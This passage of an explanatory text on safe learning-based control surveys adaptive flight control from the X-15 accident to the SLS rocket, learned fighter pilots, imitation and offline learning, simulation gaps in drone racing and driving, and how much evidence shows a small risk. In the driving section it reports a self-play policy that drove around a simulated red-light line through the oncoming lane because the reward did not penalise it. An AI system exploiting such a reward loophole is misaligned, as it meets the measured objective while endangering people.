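The gain was therefore meant to settle at the verge of instability, where the tail oscillated very slightly. This *critical gain* gave the fastest response that was still stable, and the MH-96 found it without measuring airspeed or air density. Like an exploratory input in dual control, the slight oscillation revealed how effective the tail was at that moment.

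### Sixty-five flights

The MH-96 helped most during re-entry. Its high gain in thin air damped the aircraft's swings before the air pressure rose rapidly. With a fixed-gain controller, the swings usually continued as the pressure rose, and their frequency changed so quickly that a pilot trying to damp them by hand could easily make them worse. In denser air, pilots rated the two kinds of controller about the same.

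The MH-96 also coped with changes that its designers had not planned for. Engineers once coated one side of the tail with experimental heat-shield material, which made that side an inch thicker than the other but did not affect handling. In a simulator, the MH-96 gave acceptable handling to versions of the aircraft that nobody could fly without it. But it hid cues that pilots relied on. The nose no longer dropped as the aircraft slowed, for example, and pilots had to push the stick forward after levelling off to land, when they would normally pull.

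In practice, the gain was rarely exactly critical. Turbulence, electrical noise and the pilot's commands could look like the start of an oscillation and push the gain down. During re-entry, slack in the mechanical controls kept the gain too high by delaying the oscillation that should have reduced it.

Large commands were more dangerous because the tail surfaces controlled both pitch and roll and could move at no more than 26 degrees per second. On two flights, pitch commands used up all the available movement, and each pilot briefly lost control in roll before recovering. Large signals had also saturated the electronics, so the gain changer could not detect the oscillation, and the gain rose when it should have fallen.

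### 15 November 1967

On its last flight, the X-15-3 carried a probe in a wingtip pod to measure shock waves. NASA (2015) recounts that the probe had flown at lower altitudes without incident, and the team assumed it would be safe at any altitude. Although the team had expanded the aircraft's envelope in small steps, nobody had tested the probe in thin air, where a high-voltage part of its commercial motor produced electric arcs.

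The times below come from *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, a set of NASA slides by Barshi, Statler and Orr. The pilot was Major Michael Adams.

| Time after launch | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 min 00 s | Arcing disturbs the electrical system at about 90,000 feet |
| 1 min 21 s | Adams reports computer and instrument warning lights |
| 1 min 33 s | He begins a planned wing-rocking manoeuvre and banks too far; the nose starts to drift right |
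| 2 min 21 s | He reports the loss of the pitch and roll dampers |
| 2 min 54 s | Ground control tells him his heading is "real good" |
| 2 min 58 s | He switches to manual control of the small steering rockets but leaves the MH-96 on |
| 3 min 46 s | The electrical disturbance ends |
| 3 min 54 s | Adams reports a spin |
| 4 min 23 s | The aircraft leaves the spin and enters an upside-down dive |
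| 4 min 30 s | The MH-96 drives the tail back and forth at its maximum speed |
| 4 min 47 s | The aircraft starts to break up |

Adams died in the accident. Barshi and colleagues think he misread his main attitude instrument after switching it to the less common of its two modes. The steering rockets, which turned the aircraft where the air was too thin for the tail to work, had also fired only intermittently, and the adaptive gain probably contributed to that. The MH-96 engaged the rockets when its gain was high, which normally meant the air was thin, but electrical noise could lower the gain.

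### How far was the adaptive controller to blame?

Dydek and colleagues mainly blame the controller for the accident. They built a computer model of the X-15 and the MH-96, and represented the electrical disturbance as a sudden 80% loss of effectiveness in the right half of the tail. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, left its planned path near the top of the climb and went into a spin. The gain also began to oscillate, as in the real accident. When they replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller, the aircraft completed the manoeuvre. They conclude that with modern controllers, all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have ended safely.

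That goes well beyond what the simulation can support. The 80% loss was a stand-in chosen for the study, and it did not reproduce the excessive wing rocking or the recovery from the spin. The model's control inputs were the engine, tail surfaces and rudder, but not the steering rockets Adams depended on at high altitude. A simple automatic controller replaced the pilot, so the simulation could not include a misread instrument.

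NASA's later reviews start with the electrical fault. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, trace the loss of control to failures in the electrical power, flight control and instruments that also affected the pilot's decisions. Barshi and colleagues think Adams could very likely have recovered if ground control had ended the mission at the first clear signs of trouble. But they also attribute the destruction of the aircraft to loads from the MH-96's oscillation, and think switching the MH-96 off would probably have prevented the oscillation.

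The NASA account is more convincing about how the spin began, because it relies on recorded times and a known electrical fault. The MH-96 adaptive controller probably did not start the accident. In both accounts, however, it prevented recovery from the dive, which was the last chance to survive. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, describe the accident as the only one up to then that had killed the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

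The MH-96's weakness was also known before the flight. Two pilots had already briefly lost roll control, but each system's anomalies seemed harmless on their own. *Describing function analysis*, an old pencil-and-paper technique for predicting when a nonlinear controller will oscillate, later explained the final oscillation. Jeb Orr, who worked on the NASA reviews, warned that designers who relied only on simulation might have missed it.

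### What a stability proof adds

The MH-96 had no proof that its adjustments would keep the aircraft stable. From the 1970s onwards, control theorists developed adaptive controllers that did, usually with a Lyapunov function like the ones that certify safe regions for exploration. A one-variable example shows how. Let x be a deviation that the controller should remove, u its command, and θ an unknown number that describes how fast the deviation grows by itself:

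dx/dt = θx + u

The controller keeps an estimate θ̂, applies u = −(θ̂ + 1)x and updates the estimate by dθ̂/dt = γx², where γ sets the speed of learning. Now define

V = x² + (θ − θ̂)²/γ

V is the squared deviation, x², plus the squared error of the estimate. Its rate of change is dV/dt = −2x², because the terms containing the unknown θ cancel. So V falls whenever x is not zero, and x must approach zero whatever the value of θ.

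The guarantee ensures that the controller is stable, but the deviation can still exceed what the aircraft can tolerate before it shrinks. For example, with θ = 3, γ = 1, a starting deviation of 1 and a starting estimate of 0, the deviation grows to 2.2 before it shrinks, and the estimate ends up at 4.2 instead of 3. An aircraft that can tolerate a deviation of only 2 would break up before the controller could reduce it.

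Noise also pushes the estimate up, and because x² is never negative, the estimate can't come back down. In steady turbulence it keeps rising for ever. The real tail responds with a delay that the equation leaves out, so a high enough estimate will make the aircraft oscillate. Engineers therefore cap the estimate or add a *leakage* term that continually pulls it back towards a default value.

They also have to prevent the controller from adapting incorrectly when the tail reaches a limit. The modern controller of Dydek and colleagues calculates how much of the tracking error comes from a limit on the tail's travel and adapts only to the rest. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010), the journal version of their study, describes this as an allowance for *magnitude* saturation, a limit on how far a surface can move. NASA's 1971 report attributes much of the X-15's trouble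 to limits on how fast the surfaces could move, so the stability guarantee may not cover the failure that destroyed the aircraft.

NASA gave a learning controller more freedom in tests on a modified F-15 in the 2000s. A neural network adjusted the controls in flight after software froze one of the horizontal tail surfaces to simulate damage. The pilot could switch off both the network and the simulated failure. The network generally improved the pitch response, but it also made the aircraft prone to roll oscillations that the pilot's corrections helped sustain. An adaptive controller that changes how the aircraft responds can also change how the pilot flies, and a proof about the aircraft alone does not cover the pilot's behavior.

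### A gain that returns to one

The adaptive controller on NASA's Space Launch System (SLS), the rocket of the Artemis Moon programme, is a direct descendant of the MH-96 with much less freedom. A conventional controller steers the rocket, and the adaptive part only multiplies its commands by a number k. VanZwieten, Wall and colleagues (2023), in *Path to First Flight of Adaptive Augmenting Control*, give a simplified equation for k:

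(1/c)·dk/dt = K_e·y_e − K_s·y_s − (k − 1)

The first term on the right raises k when the rocket responds more sluggishly than a reference model. The second lowers k when the steering commands contain fast oscillations, which may come from the rocket bending or fuel sloshing. The last, a leakage term, pulls k back to 1, where the conventional controller acts alone. The constant c sets the speed of adaptation. If a sluggish response holds the first term at 0.3 and nothing oscillates, k settles at 1.3, then returns to 1 when the response is back to normal.

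The MH-96 kept raising its gain until the aircraft began to oscillate, while the SLS controller adapts only when something is wrong. An early version of the SLS controller also kept k between 0.5 and 2. Rocket designers normally require that the gain can double or halve before the rocket becomes unstable, so if the rocket matched its model, k could use up this safety margin but not exceed it.

In *Robust, Practical Adaptive Control for Launch Vehicles*, Orr and VanZwieten tested an early version in ten simulated cases. The conventional controller lost the rocket in four of them, and the adaptive gain saved it each time. In one, the aerodynamic force that tips the rocket over was three times as large as expected, and k rose to about 1.5 to hold the rocket steady in a strong wind. In another, the rocket bent at a frequency 30% lower than expected, and k fell almost to its lower limit before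 the bending could build up. Because the designers chose the cases to suit the controller's abilities and simulated only motion in pitch, the results show that the idea can work but not how often it would save a real rocket.

VanZwieten and colleagues report a Lyapunov stability proof for a modified version of the terms that raise k and pull it back to 1. They knew of no such proof for the term that lowers k, so they used describing function analysis, the technique that had explained the X-15's oscillation. They also checked whether any variation of k within its limits could make the rocket unstable. In detailed simulations, the adaptive part increased the margin before instability by an average of 5 decibels, or a factor of about 1.8.

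NASA then tested the software on a piloted F/A-18 in 2013 because a fighter, unlike a rocket, can repeat a test many times. The aircraft imitated the slow response of the SLS along 95 rocket-like trajectories. In other tests, the engineers deliberately destabilised a vibration in the aircraft's structure, and the adaptive gain suppressed it. In *Launch Vehicle Manual Steering with Adaptive Augmenting Control*, Hanson, Miller and colleagues describe flights made to check for harmful interactions between the adaptive gain and a person steering by hand, which had been one of the MH-96's problems.

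The SLS made its first flight, without a crew, on 16 November 2022. The gain stayed within 10% of 1 for nearly the whole ascent. It left that range only in yaw, between about 110 and 130 seconds, when the boosters were burning out unevenly, and it was still well within the range predicted by simulation. In roll, the gain was more active than expected, probably because the model left out friction in the engine mounts. The flight is good evidence that the adaptive part does no harm on a normal launch, but the rocket hardly needed it, so there is little evidence from this flight about whether it would rescue an abnormal one.

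### Learned pilots on the X-62A

A neural network that flies a whole dogfight has far more freedom than a single multiplier between fixed limits. DARPA, the US defence research agency, trained such networks on simulated F-16s and moved them to a real one, the X-62A, in December 2022, according to its *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). Engineers revised the software between flights. The X-62A later carried the Guardrails safety monitor while a human pilot flew it.

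DefenseScoop (2024) reports that the programme made 21 test flights up to September 2023 and that its engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during that time. The team borrowed the step-by-step approach of envelope expansion, so the learned pilot flew defensive manoeuvres against a crewed F-16 before moving on to attacks. According to Edwards Air Force Base, the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 mph in the nose-to-nose engagements.

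Safety pilots on board could switch off the learned pilot, but AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight* reports that they never had to. Flying reports that the learned pilot followed all the training rules. In May 2024, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in the aircraft while it pursued a crewed jet at more than 550 mph (Copp, 2024, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*).

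This is an impressive record for a learned policy in a real fighter, but the software changed by an average of nearly 5,000 lines per flight, so the 21 flights tested a series of different systems. The off switch was also a weak safeguard at the closest range. Two aircraft closing at 1,200 mph cover 2,000 feet in 1.1 seconds, which leaves a safety pilot hardly any time to notice a mistake and steer away. The separation rules and the gradual build-up probably did more to prevent a collision.

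Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) describes eight flights in which an AI agent used an infrared sensor to intercept a T-38 jet a total of 27 times. Earlier tests used simulated target data, so these flights exposed the agent to real measurement errors. Integrating the agent with the aircraft and testing it on the ground took three months.

In April 2026, a parallel programme put another company's agent on the X-62A and tested stricter safety rules to keep an autonomous aircraft within limits its users set, according to EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*.

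### Limiting a learned controller's authority

A designer can also place a learned controller beside a conventional one that corrects it. Sayyed and Sinha (2026), in *Complex Aircraft Maneuvering using Reinforcement-Learning-Augmented Sliding Mode-Based Control*, tried this on a simulated F-18 that has to recover from a spin. The command to the control surfaces is

u = u_learned + ζ·u_sliding

where ζ sets the authority of the conventional part, a *sliding-mode controller*. This kind of controller combines the tracking error, its rate of change and its accumulated total into one number s, and pushes hard against the sign of s until s is close to zero. It resists disturbances well, but it can make the control surfaces chatter.

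The learned policy can be wrong by only a limited amount, because its commands have fixed limits. Sayyed and Sinha treat that error as one more disturbance. They prove that s shrinks towards zero if

ζε > δ̄ + d̄

where ε is the minimum strength of the sliding-mode correction, δ̄ is the largest effect of an error by the learned policy, and d̄ is the largest outside disturbance. If the policy's errors can contribute 2 units and gusts 0.5, any correction stronger than 2.5 units will do at ζ = 1. The proof does not depend on how the policy was trained, so it would also cover a bad policy.

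In the simulated spin, the learned policy alone recovered fastest. Combining it with the sliding-mode controller was almost as fast, with much less chatter, while the sliding-mode controller alone took 8 to 10 seconds longer. The combination helped most when the policy was only partly trained. On its own, the partly trained policy overshot and oscillated, and adding the sliding-mode controller largely fixed both problems. In 1,000 trials from random starting conditions, the combination with a fully trained policy generally ended within half a degree of the target angle of attack.

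However, the controller in these tests does not always satisfy the condition in the proof. To give the learned policy room to act, Sayyed and Sinha set ζ to 1 only when an angle is more than 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees) off target, and to 0 otherwise. When ζ is 0, the left side of the condition is zero and the proof no longer applies. They argue that the policy's errors stay small in that region, but they base this on simulation results.

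The proof also leaves out the limits on how far the control surfaces can move. If the elevator is already at its stop, a stronger correction has no effect, however large ε is. The 1,000 trials did not vary the aerodynamics or add disturbances. All the results for the fully trained policy come from a single training run. The aerodynamic model is also least reliable in the conditions of a real spin.

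## Can the mistakes be made in simulation or in recorded data instead?

A simulated F-18 can go into a spin a thousand times without hurting anyone. A policy can also learn by copying a skilled driver, or from a record of what other drivers did and how it turned out. These methods avoid dangerous trials, but the policy learns only about situations that the simulator, the demonstrations or the record contain.

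### One slip in a thousand

*Imitation learning* trains a policy to predict what an expert would do in each state. It needs no reward and no trial and error, and ordinary cars can record any amount of competent driving. But the policy's actions determine which states come next. If it steers slightly too far to the right, the car gets closer to the kerb than the expert ever drove, and the policy has no examples of what to do there.

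Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a bound on how far such errors can compound. Suppose the policy disagrees with the expert with probability ε in the states that the expert visits. The chance of at least one slip in T steps is at most εT. After a slip, the policy may be in unfamiliar states and could err at every remaining step, of which there are at most T. The expected number of errors is therefore at most

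εT × T = εT²

For ε = 0.001 and T = 1,000, which is 100 seconds of driving at ten decisions a second, the bound is 1,000 errors, or one at every step. Without compounding, the policy would make one error on average. Errors usually compound less on real roads than in the worst case, but some problems come close to it. Ross and colleagues cite one in which each correct answer depends on the previous one, and for these numbers their formula gives about 284 errors.

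They also tested imitation in a racing game, on a track floating in space that the kart can fall off. A human steered, and a simple policy learned to copy the steering from the game's images. Training on more of the human's laps did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were very similar and did not show how to recover from a mistake.

Their remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects the missing examples:

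1. Train a policy on the expert's driving.
2. Let the policy drive, and record the states it gets into.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the data, train a new policy on all of it, and return to step 2.

With one lap per round, the kart almost never fell off after five rounds and never did after 15.

If a policy disagrees with the expert with probability ε in the states that the policy itself visits, the extra cost is at most uεT. Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can always recover with only one step's worth of added cost, u is 1, and the bound in the example falls from 1,000 to 1. But if one error can ruin the whole run, u can be as large as T, and the bound is no better than before. DAgger therefore helps much more with recoverable errors than with irreversible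 ones.

It also requires letting a half-trained policy drive. The game put a fallen kart back on the track, but training with a real car would require a simulator or an expert ready to take the wheel.

Modern driving networks still have this weakness. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) shows two versions of the same network starting close to the edge of a road. The version trained by imitation steered too little and drifted off the road. The other version, after training on many such states by reinforcement learning in a simulator, slowed down and returned to its lane. This is only one example, but it fits the theory.

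### A helicopter that did not need to explore

A computer can also learn how a vehicle or aircraft responds to its controls from an expert's demonstrations. *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2005) proposes *apprenticeship learning*, in which the computer never takes an action solely to explore. For an autonomous helicopter, a pilot demonstrates the task, and the computer fits a model of the helicopter to the recorded flights and finds the best policy for that model. If the policy flies worse than the pilot, the computer adds the failed flight to its data and tries again. Algorithms that deliberately visit every poorly understood state until they have an accurate model would have had to try states that lead to a crash.

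They proved that this works after a limited number of attempts. The pilot's flights make the model accurate in the states the pilot visits, so the model correctly predicts how well the pilot's policy performs. The computer picks a policy that is predicted to perform at least as well. If that policy performs worse than the pilot's in reality, the prediction must have been too high, so the policy must have visited states that the model gets wrong. The failed flight supplies data on those states, and this can happen only a limited number of times before the model is accurate in every state that matters.

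The theorem limits the number of failures, but any of those failures could be a crash. Abbeel and Ng's practical argument for safety is that a policy meant to fly well is usually gentler than one meant to explore. None of the dozens of policies they had flown deliberately jerked the helicopter back and forth. Their first crash happened when a human pilot exploring the limits moved the sticks through their extreme ranges, which made the rotor head disintegrate in mid-air. The group later used a pilot's demonstrations to teach a helicopter aerobatics such as flips and rolls.

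### Actions that nobody took

*Offline reinforcement learning* learns from a fixed record of states, actions and rewards, without collecting new data. Unlike plain imitation, it can learn which of the recorded actions worked best and so combine the good parts of different drives. Q-learning looks suitable because its update works no matter who chose the action.

The trouble comes from the term max Q(s′,a′), which compares all the actions available in the next state, including those nobody took. Suppose every recorded driver braked when a pedestrian was 15 m ahead. The network has no example of not braking there, so it may extrapolate from open roads, where not braking is best. If its estimate for not braking is too high, the maximum selects it and the update passes the error back to earlier states. An estimate that is too low does less harm because the maximum leaves it out.

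Random errors alone can cause this bias. If four actions are all worth 0 and their estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is about 1.0 on average. With ten actions it is about 1.5. A learner that could act would try the overrated action, receive less reward than estimated and lower the estimate, but a learner limited to a fixed record cannot make this correction.

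The usual remedy is *pessimism*, which means lowering the estimated value of actions that the data do not support. Suppose an ensemble of networks gives braking an average value of −3 with a disagreement of 0.5, and gives not braking −1 with a disagreement of 4. Subtracting the disagreement leaves −3.5 for braking and −5 for not braking, so the policy brakes. Conservative Q-learning, a method from 2020, is pessimistic without measuring uncertainty. It lowers the estimates of actions that look attractive and raises those of actions in the recorded data.

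Offline learning penalises uncertain actions because no later trial will resolve the uncertainty, whereas safe exploration often rewards them. This pessimism keeps the policy close to what people in the record did. It also gives little guidance in an emergency that the record does not cover, because every action is then unfamiliar.

Recorded data can also be used to train a simulator called a *learned world model*, a network that predicts what will follow each action so that a policy can practise on its predictions. Abbeel and Ng's helicopter model was an early, simple example, and recent models can generate whole traffic scenes. But each prediction starts from the previous one, so errors compound much as they do in imitation. In Abbeel and Ng's analysis, the bound on the resulting error in a policy's total reward also grows with the square of the number of steps. Training also favours behaviour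 for which the model wrongly predicts high rewards, which is why SOOPER, for example, penalised disagreement between its models.

### When the physics is wrong

Most simulators rely on equations written by engineers, and these are wrong in places too. The *simulation gap* is the difference between how a simulator behaves and how the real world does. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) reports an example from early experiments. The simulator did not limit tyre grip, and the policy learned to take sharp curves at speeds impossible in reality.

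They fixed this with *domain randomisation*, which varies the simulator's physics so that the policy has to work under a range of conditions. Each simulated car received a friction coefficient between 0.7 and 1.3, which the policy could not observe. On a curve with a radius of 20 m, the highest possible speed then ranges from 42 to 57 km/h. To be safe without knowing the friction, the policy must take the curve at 42 km/h or less, so a wider friction range makes it more cautious. They also varied the response to steering and acceleration by up to 10% either way. Without this, their policies made no meaningful progress in CARLA, a different simulator with more complex vehicle dynamics.

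Randomisation covers only the range the engineers choose. Ice has a friction coefficient of around 0.1, so none of these simulated cars drove on anything like it.

### Fifty seconds of real flight

Engineers can also measure how a simulator differs from reality and correct it. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) did this in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* for Swift, a small racing drone that flies itself using a camera and motion sensors. The track had seven square gates, and each lap was 75 m long. Swift's software estimated the drone's position and speed, and a small neural network turned the estimate into commands for thrust and rotation.

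The network trained by flying 100 simulated drones at once. It earned reward for getting closer to the next gate, keeping the gate in view and flying smoothly, and lost 5 points for crashing. Training ran for 100 million steps, which took 50 minutes on one workstation.

The drone then flew the real track for about 50 seconds in total, while external cameras recorded its true position. Kaufmann and colleagues compared these recordings with the simulator's predicted accelerations and the drone's estimates of its own position. The acceleration errors were largely repeatable, so the corrected simulator used the five most similar recorded moments to adjust its physics. The position errors varied randomly, so a Gaussian process generated new errors of the same kind. The network trained for another 20 million steps in the corrected simulator. A second round of corrections brought almost no further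 improvement.

In simulated tests with realistic physics or sensor errors, a policy trained with domain randomisation could not complete a single lap, while Swift's policy succeeded. The comparison favoured Swift because the sensor errors in the tests came from the model it had trained on. The other methods did better when Kaufmann and colleagues gave them access to that error model, but they still did not finish reliably.

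Swift then raced three human champions and won 15 of 25 races, including most of those against each champion. It also set the fastest time by half a second. If Swift and the champions were equally good, Swift would still win at least 15 of 25 races about a fifth of the time, so the races show that it was at the champions' level but not clearly above it.

We can learn more about simulation from Swift's ten losses than from its wins. Swift collided with its opponent in four of them and with a gate in another four, and was simply slower in the other two. Its policy received no information about the other drone. It also hadn't been trained to recover from a crash, whereas the human pilots could hit something at full speed and carry on if the drone still flew. Its camera software relied on the track looking as it had in training, so a change in lighting could make it fail.

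### From one camera to a lost final

Swift needed external cameras to measure the gap. *On Your Own* (2025) describes a system that raced at a professional level without such measurements. In April 2025, a team from Delft University of Technology also raced without them, at a public competition in Abu Dhabi, with a drone that carried only one camera and motion sensors. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes how the drone beat the other autonomous drones in a time trial and then three human champions in a knockout tournament. It flew two laps through 11 gates in 16.56 seconds and reached 100 km/h. The human finalist had needed 20.74 seconds to win the semi-final.

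The team relied on heavy domain randomisation, typically varying motor and aerodynamic parameters by 40 or 50%. On the fastest lap, the measured forces differed greatly from the standard model's predictions, occasionally by more than 30%, yet the drone stayed under control.

The simulator predicted lap times well but crashes less well. Guido de Croon, one of the researchers, told Live Science (*World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots*) that the training simulator modelled physics but not vision. The policy therefore trained on accurate positions, while the real drone had to work out its position from blurred or corrupted images. The network that won the time trial completed about 90% of its simulated runs but only five of seven real ones. Seven flights are too few to establish that the rates differ, but both crashes happened because hard turns pushed the accelerometer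 past its 16 g limit and the drone lost track of its position. The team solved this by switching to predicted accelerations whenever the sensor reached its limit.

In a race between four autonomous drones, the Delft drone flew into one it was lapping because it had no way to detect other drones.

By the next championship, in January 2026, the drones were faster and the Delft team won the main multi-drone race, according to Business Wire's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026). But Khaleej Times' *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* reports that in the final between a human and an AI, Minchan Kim beat a drone from the Technology Innovation Institute by five heats to four, after the drone clipped a gate in the last heat and could not recover. Aaesha Al Shehhi, a researcher on the losing team, said that unfamiliar lighting can affect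 the camera and that a nearby drone can disturb the sensors until the drone loses control. The team had trained with simulated disturbances, but in her experience some problems appear only after a real flight.

### Traffic that reacts

A driving simulator also has to supply other road users. The simplest method, *log replay*, moves them exactly as they moved in a recording. This works only while the learner drives much like the recorded driver. Suppose the recorded car drove at 50 km/h with another car 15 m behind it. If the learner slows to 30 km/h, the replayed car keeps going at 50 km/h and hits the learner from behind in under three seconds. The learner may learn to treat slowing down as dangerous.

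In *closed-loop* traffic, the other vehicles respond to the learner's driving. Some simulators use a simple rule that keeps each car at a suitable distance from the one in front. Others use *self-play*, in which copies of the learning policy drive the other cars too, so all the cars drive badly at first and improve together. Robotaxi companies such as Waymo also use simulators with reactive traffic.

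Gigaflow, a self-play system from 2025, drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents. For human drivers, *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) cites one police-reported crash per 800,000 km in the United States, and estimates as high as one crash per 24,800 km in San Francisco. But Gigaflow's figure comes from driving among copies of itself, which had learned to accommodate one another.

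Recorded traffic is a harder test. Sisask and colleagues trained two smaller self-play policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia, one on the equivalent of 57 years of driving and the other on 630. They then tested each in real situations recorded by Waymo, with rule-driven cars around it.

| Driver | Scenarios with a collision |
|---|---|
| Recorded human | 0.61% |
| Gigaflow | 0.43% |
| Policy with 57 years of practice | 2.20% |
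| Policy with 630 years of practice | 4.32% |

The policy with less practice used a different type of network, a transformer, and did better. Gigaflow's apparent lead over humans means little, because the human drivers presumably did not crash in reality. Some of the collisions must be artefacts of the test. In a fifth of the 56 failures that Sisask and colleagues examined, another vehicle had simply appeared in front of the policy's car or inside it.

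Self-play does not always produce a better policy than training in simpler traffic. In *DriveZero* (2026), policies trained with up to ten copies of themselves scored about the same in six closed-loop tests as one trained among recorded and rule-driven cars, despite twice as many training updates. Results also depend on how self-play is done. *Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation* (2026) tested a policy on 512 recorded motorway scenes without further training. The policy did substantially better on every measure than one trained on the same artificial scenes with an earlier self-play method.

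These experiments use recordings of real roads, but the driving happens in a simulator. Sisask and colleagues hope to run a policy on a real car in Tartu, but they consider their current collision rates too high for that.

### Rules and hazards that nobody simulated

Crashes in a simulator harm no one, so it is the best place to make mistakes that engineers can foresee. But a policy learns to avoid only the hazards that the simulator represents and the reward penalises. Sisask and colleagues' simulator marked a red light with a line across the lane entering the junction and penalised any car that crossed the line. In about 16% of the 110 red-light violations they inspected, the policy had driven around the line through the oncoming lane. The simulator did not penalise this, although on a real road it would be more dangerous than running the light.

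They also staged 63 encounters between a car on a main road and one on a side road with a stop line, both driven by the policy. There were no collisions, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of cases. Hiding the stop line changed the outcome only once. The two copies of the policy could always settle which car went first, but a human on the main road would expect the other car to wait. When a pedestrian was walking over a crossing, the policy drove across in front of them in 15% of cases.

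Engineers can add such hazards once they know about them. Sisask and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for being in the junction when the light is red. Gigaflow's training already included pedestrians and cyclists as learners, and *SHRED* (2026) goes further by giving each type of road user its own way of moving and its own rewards. Some behaviour is harder to specify, such as whether a car has given way properly at a stop line. Sisask and colleagues have not found a general rule for deciding this, and propose learning it from human driving.

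The simulator's largest omission is that nothing blocks the car's view. The policy receives the exact positions of the nearest road users, including any that a wall or a parked van would hide from a real car. It could therefore train indefinitely without ever meeting a child it had no way to detect before they ran out from behind a van, and its collision rate in the simulator would not reveal this gap.

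## How much evidence does it take to show that the risk is small?

Real roads contain hazards that simulators leave out, but serious crashes are so rare that even a dangerous car can drive for a long time without one. Engineers therefore need to know how many miles without a crash are enough to show that the risk is small.

### Three divided by the miles

Suppose a car causes a death with probability p in each mile, independently of every other mile. The chance that it completes n miles without a death is

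(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

This chance falls to 5% when pn = ln 20, or about 3. If the true rate were above 3/n, a clean record over n miles would have had less than a 5% chance. So 3/n is the 95% upper bound on the rate, a shortcut called the *rule of three*. After 100 trips without a crash, for example, the bound is still 3 crashes per 100 trips.

Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to road deaths in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, so a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the same test for injuries would take 3.9 million miles without one.

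The test is also hard for a good car to pass.

| True death rate | Deaths expected in 275 million miles | Chance of a clean record |
|---|---|---|
| Same as human drivers | 3 | 5% |
| Half | 1.5 | 22% |
| One tenth | 0.3 | 74% |

A single death does not show that the car is worse than a human driver, but it raises the upper bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the fleet has to reach 435 million miles instead.

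Measuring a modest improvement takes far more driving. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet 20% safer than human drivers would need to drive 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of demonstrating the improvement. By then the fleet would have been involved in about 99 deaths, compared with 124 for human drivers over the same distance. Demonstrating a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles. They concluded that developers cannot prove safety by test driving alone before selling the cars.

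### A billion flight hours

Aviation has a much stricter target. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) calls a failure catastrophic if it would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The probability of each such failure should be on the order of one in a billion per flight hour, or less. By the rule of three, a test to show this would need 3 billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years of nonstop flying for one aircraft, or 340 years for a thousand.

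The target did not come from tests either. When British regulators set safety standards for Concorde in the 1960s, they put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. That left one per 10 million hours for all systems combined. They later assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share of that rate.

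Less serious failures may happen more often:

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths | About 1 in a billion |

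Engineers reach the bottom row by calculation. Suppose a flight computer fails once in 100,000 hours. A laboratory can check that rate by running 100 of the computers for about four months. If an aircraft carries two of them and they fail independently, both fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours.

The backup must also be working when the main system fails, but a fault may have disabled it without anyone noticing. The FAA wants designers to eliminate such hidden faults where they can, and otherwise generally to keep the chance that one is present below 1 in 1,000. At that limit, the main system may fail no more than about once in a million hours if the combination is to meet the catastrophic target. The same arithmetic applies to a safety monitor that may have stopped working months before the policy makes a dangerous mistake.

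### The same fault in both computers

Multiplying the two failure rates is valid only if the failures are independent. Two computers that run identical software and receive the same input will make the same mistake at the same moment, which is called a *common-cause failure*. If just 1% of one computer's failures also affect the other, both fail together about once in 10 million hours, a thousand times the rate that multiplication gives. If all the failures come from a fault in the shared software, the second computer adds no protection.

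The FAA counts any set of failures as a single failure unless the designer can show that they are independent, and it allows no single failure to be catastrophic, however unlikely. Having two teams write separate programs helps, but the programs can still share a sensor, a power supply or a mistake in the requirements.

Software also fails differently from parts that wear out. A program may work for years and then fail every time it receives a particular input, so an average failure rate from past flights can be misleading. Since nobody can test every state of a complex system, the FAA accepts *development assurance*, in which engineers check that the requirements are complete and correct, that the design meets them, and that a fault in one part cannot spread. The more severe the possible failure, the more rigorous these checks have to be.

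Tracing every part of the software to a requirement is difficult with a neural network, because nobody writes a requirement for each of its millions of weights. A verified monitor can provide much of the safety evidence instead, as long as it does not depend on the same camera or assumptions as the network.

### 271 million miles without a driver

For robotaxis, the main public evidence is a count of crashes. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles with no human driver in the car through June 2026. It compares its crash rates with those of human drivers on surface streets in the same areas, counting crashes regardless of who was at fault.

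| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
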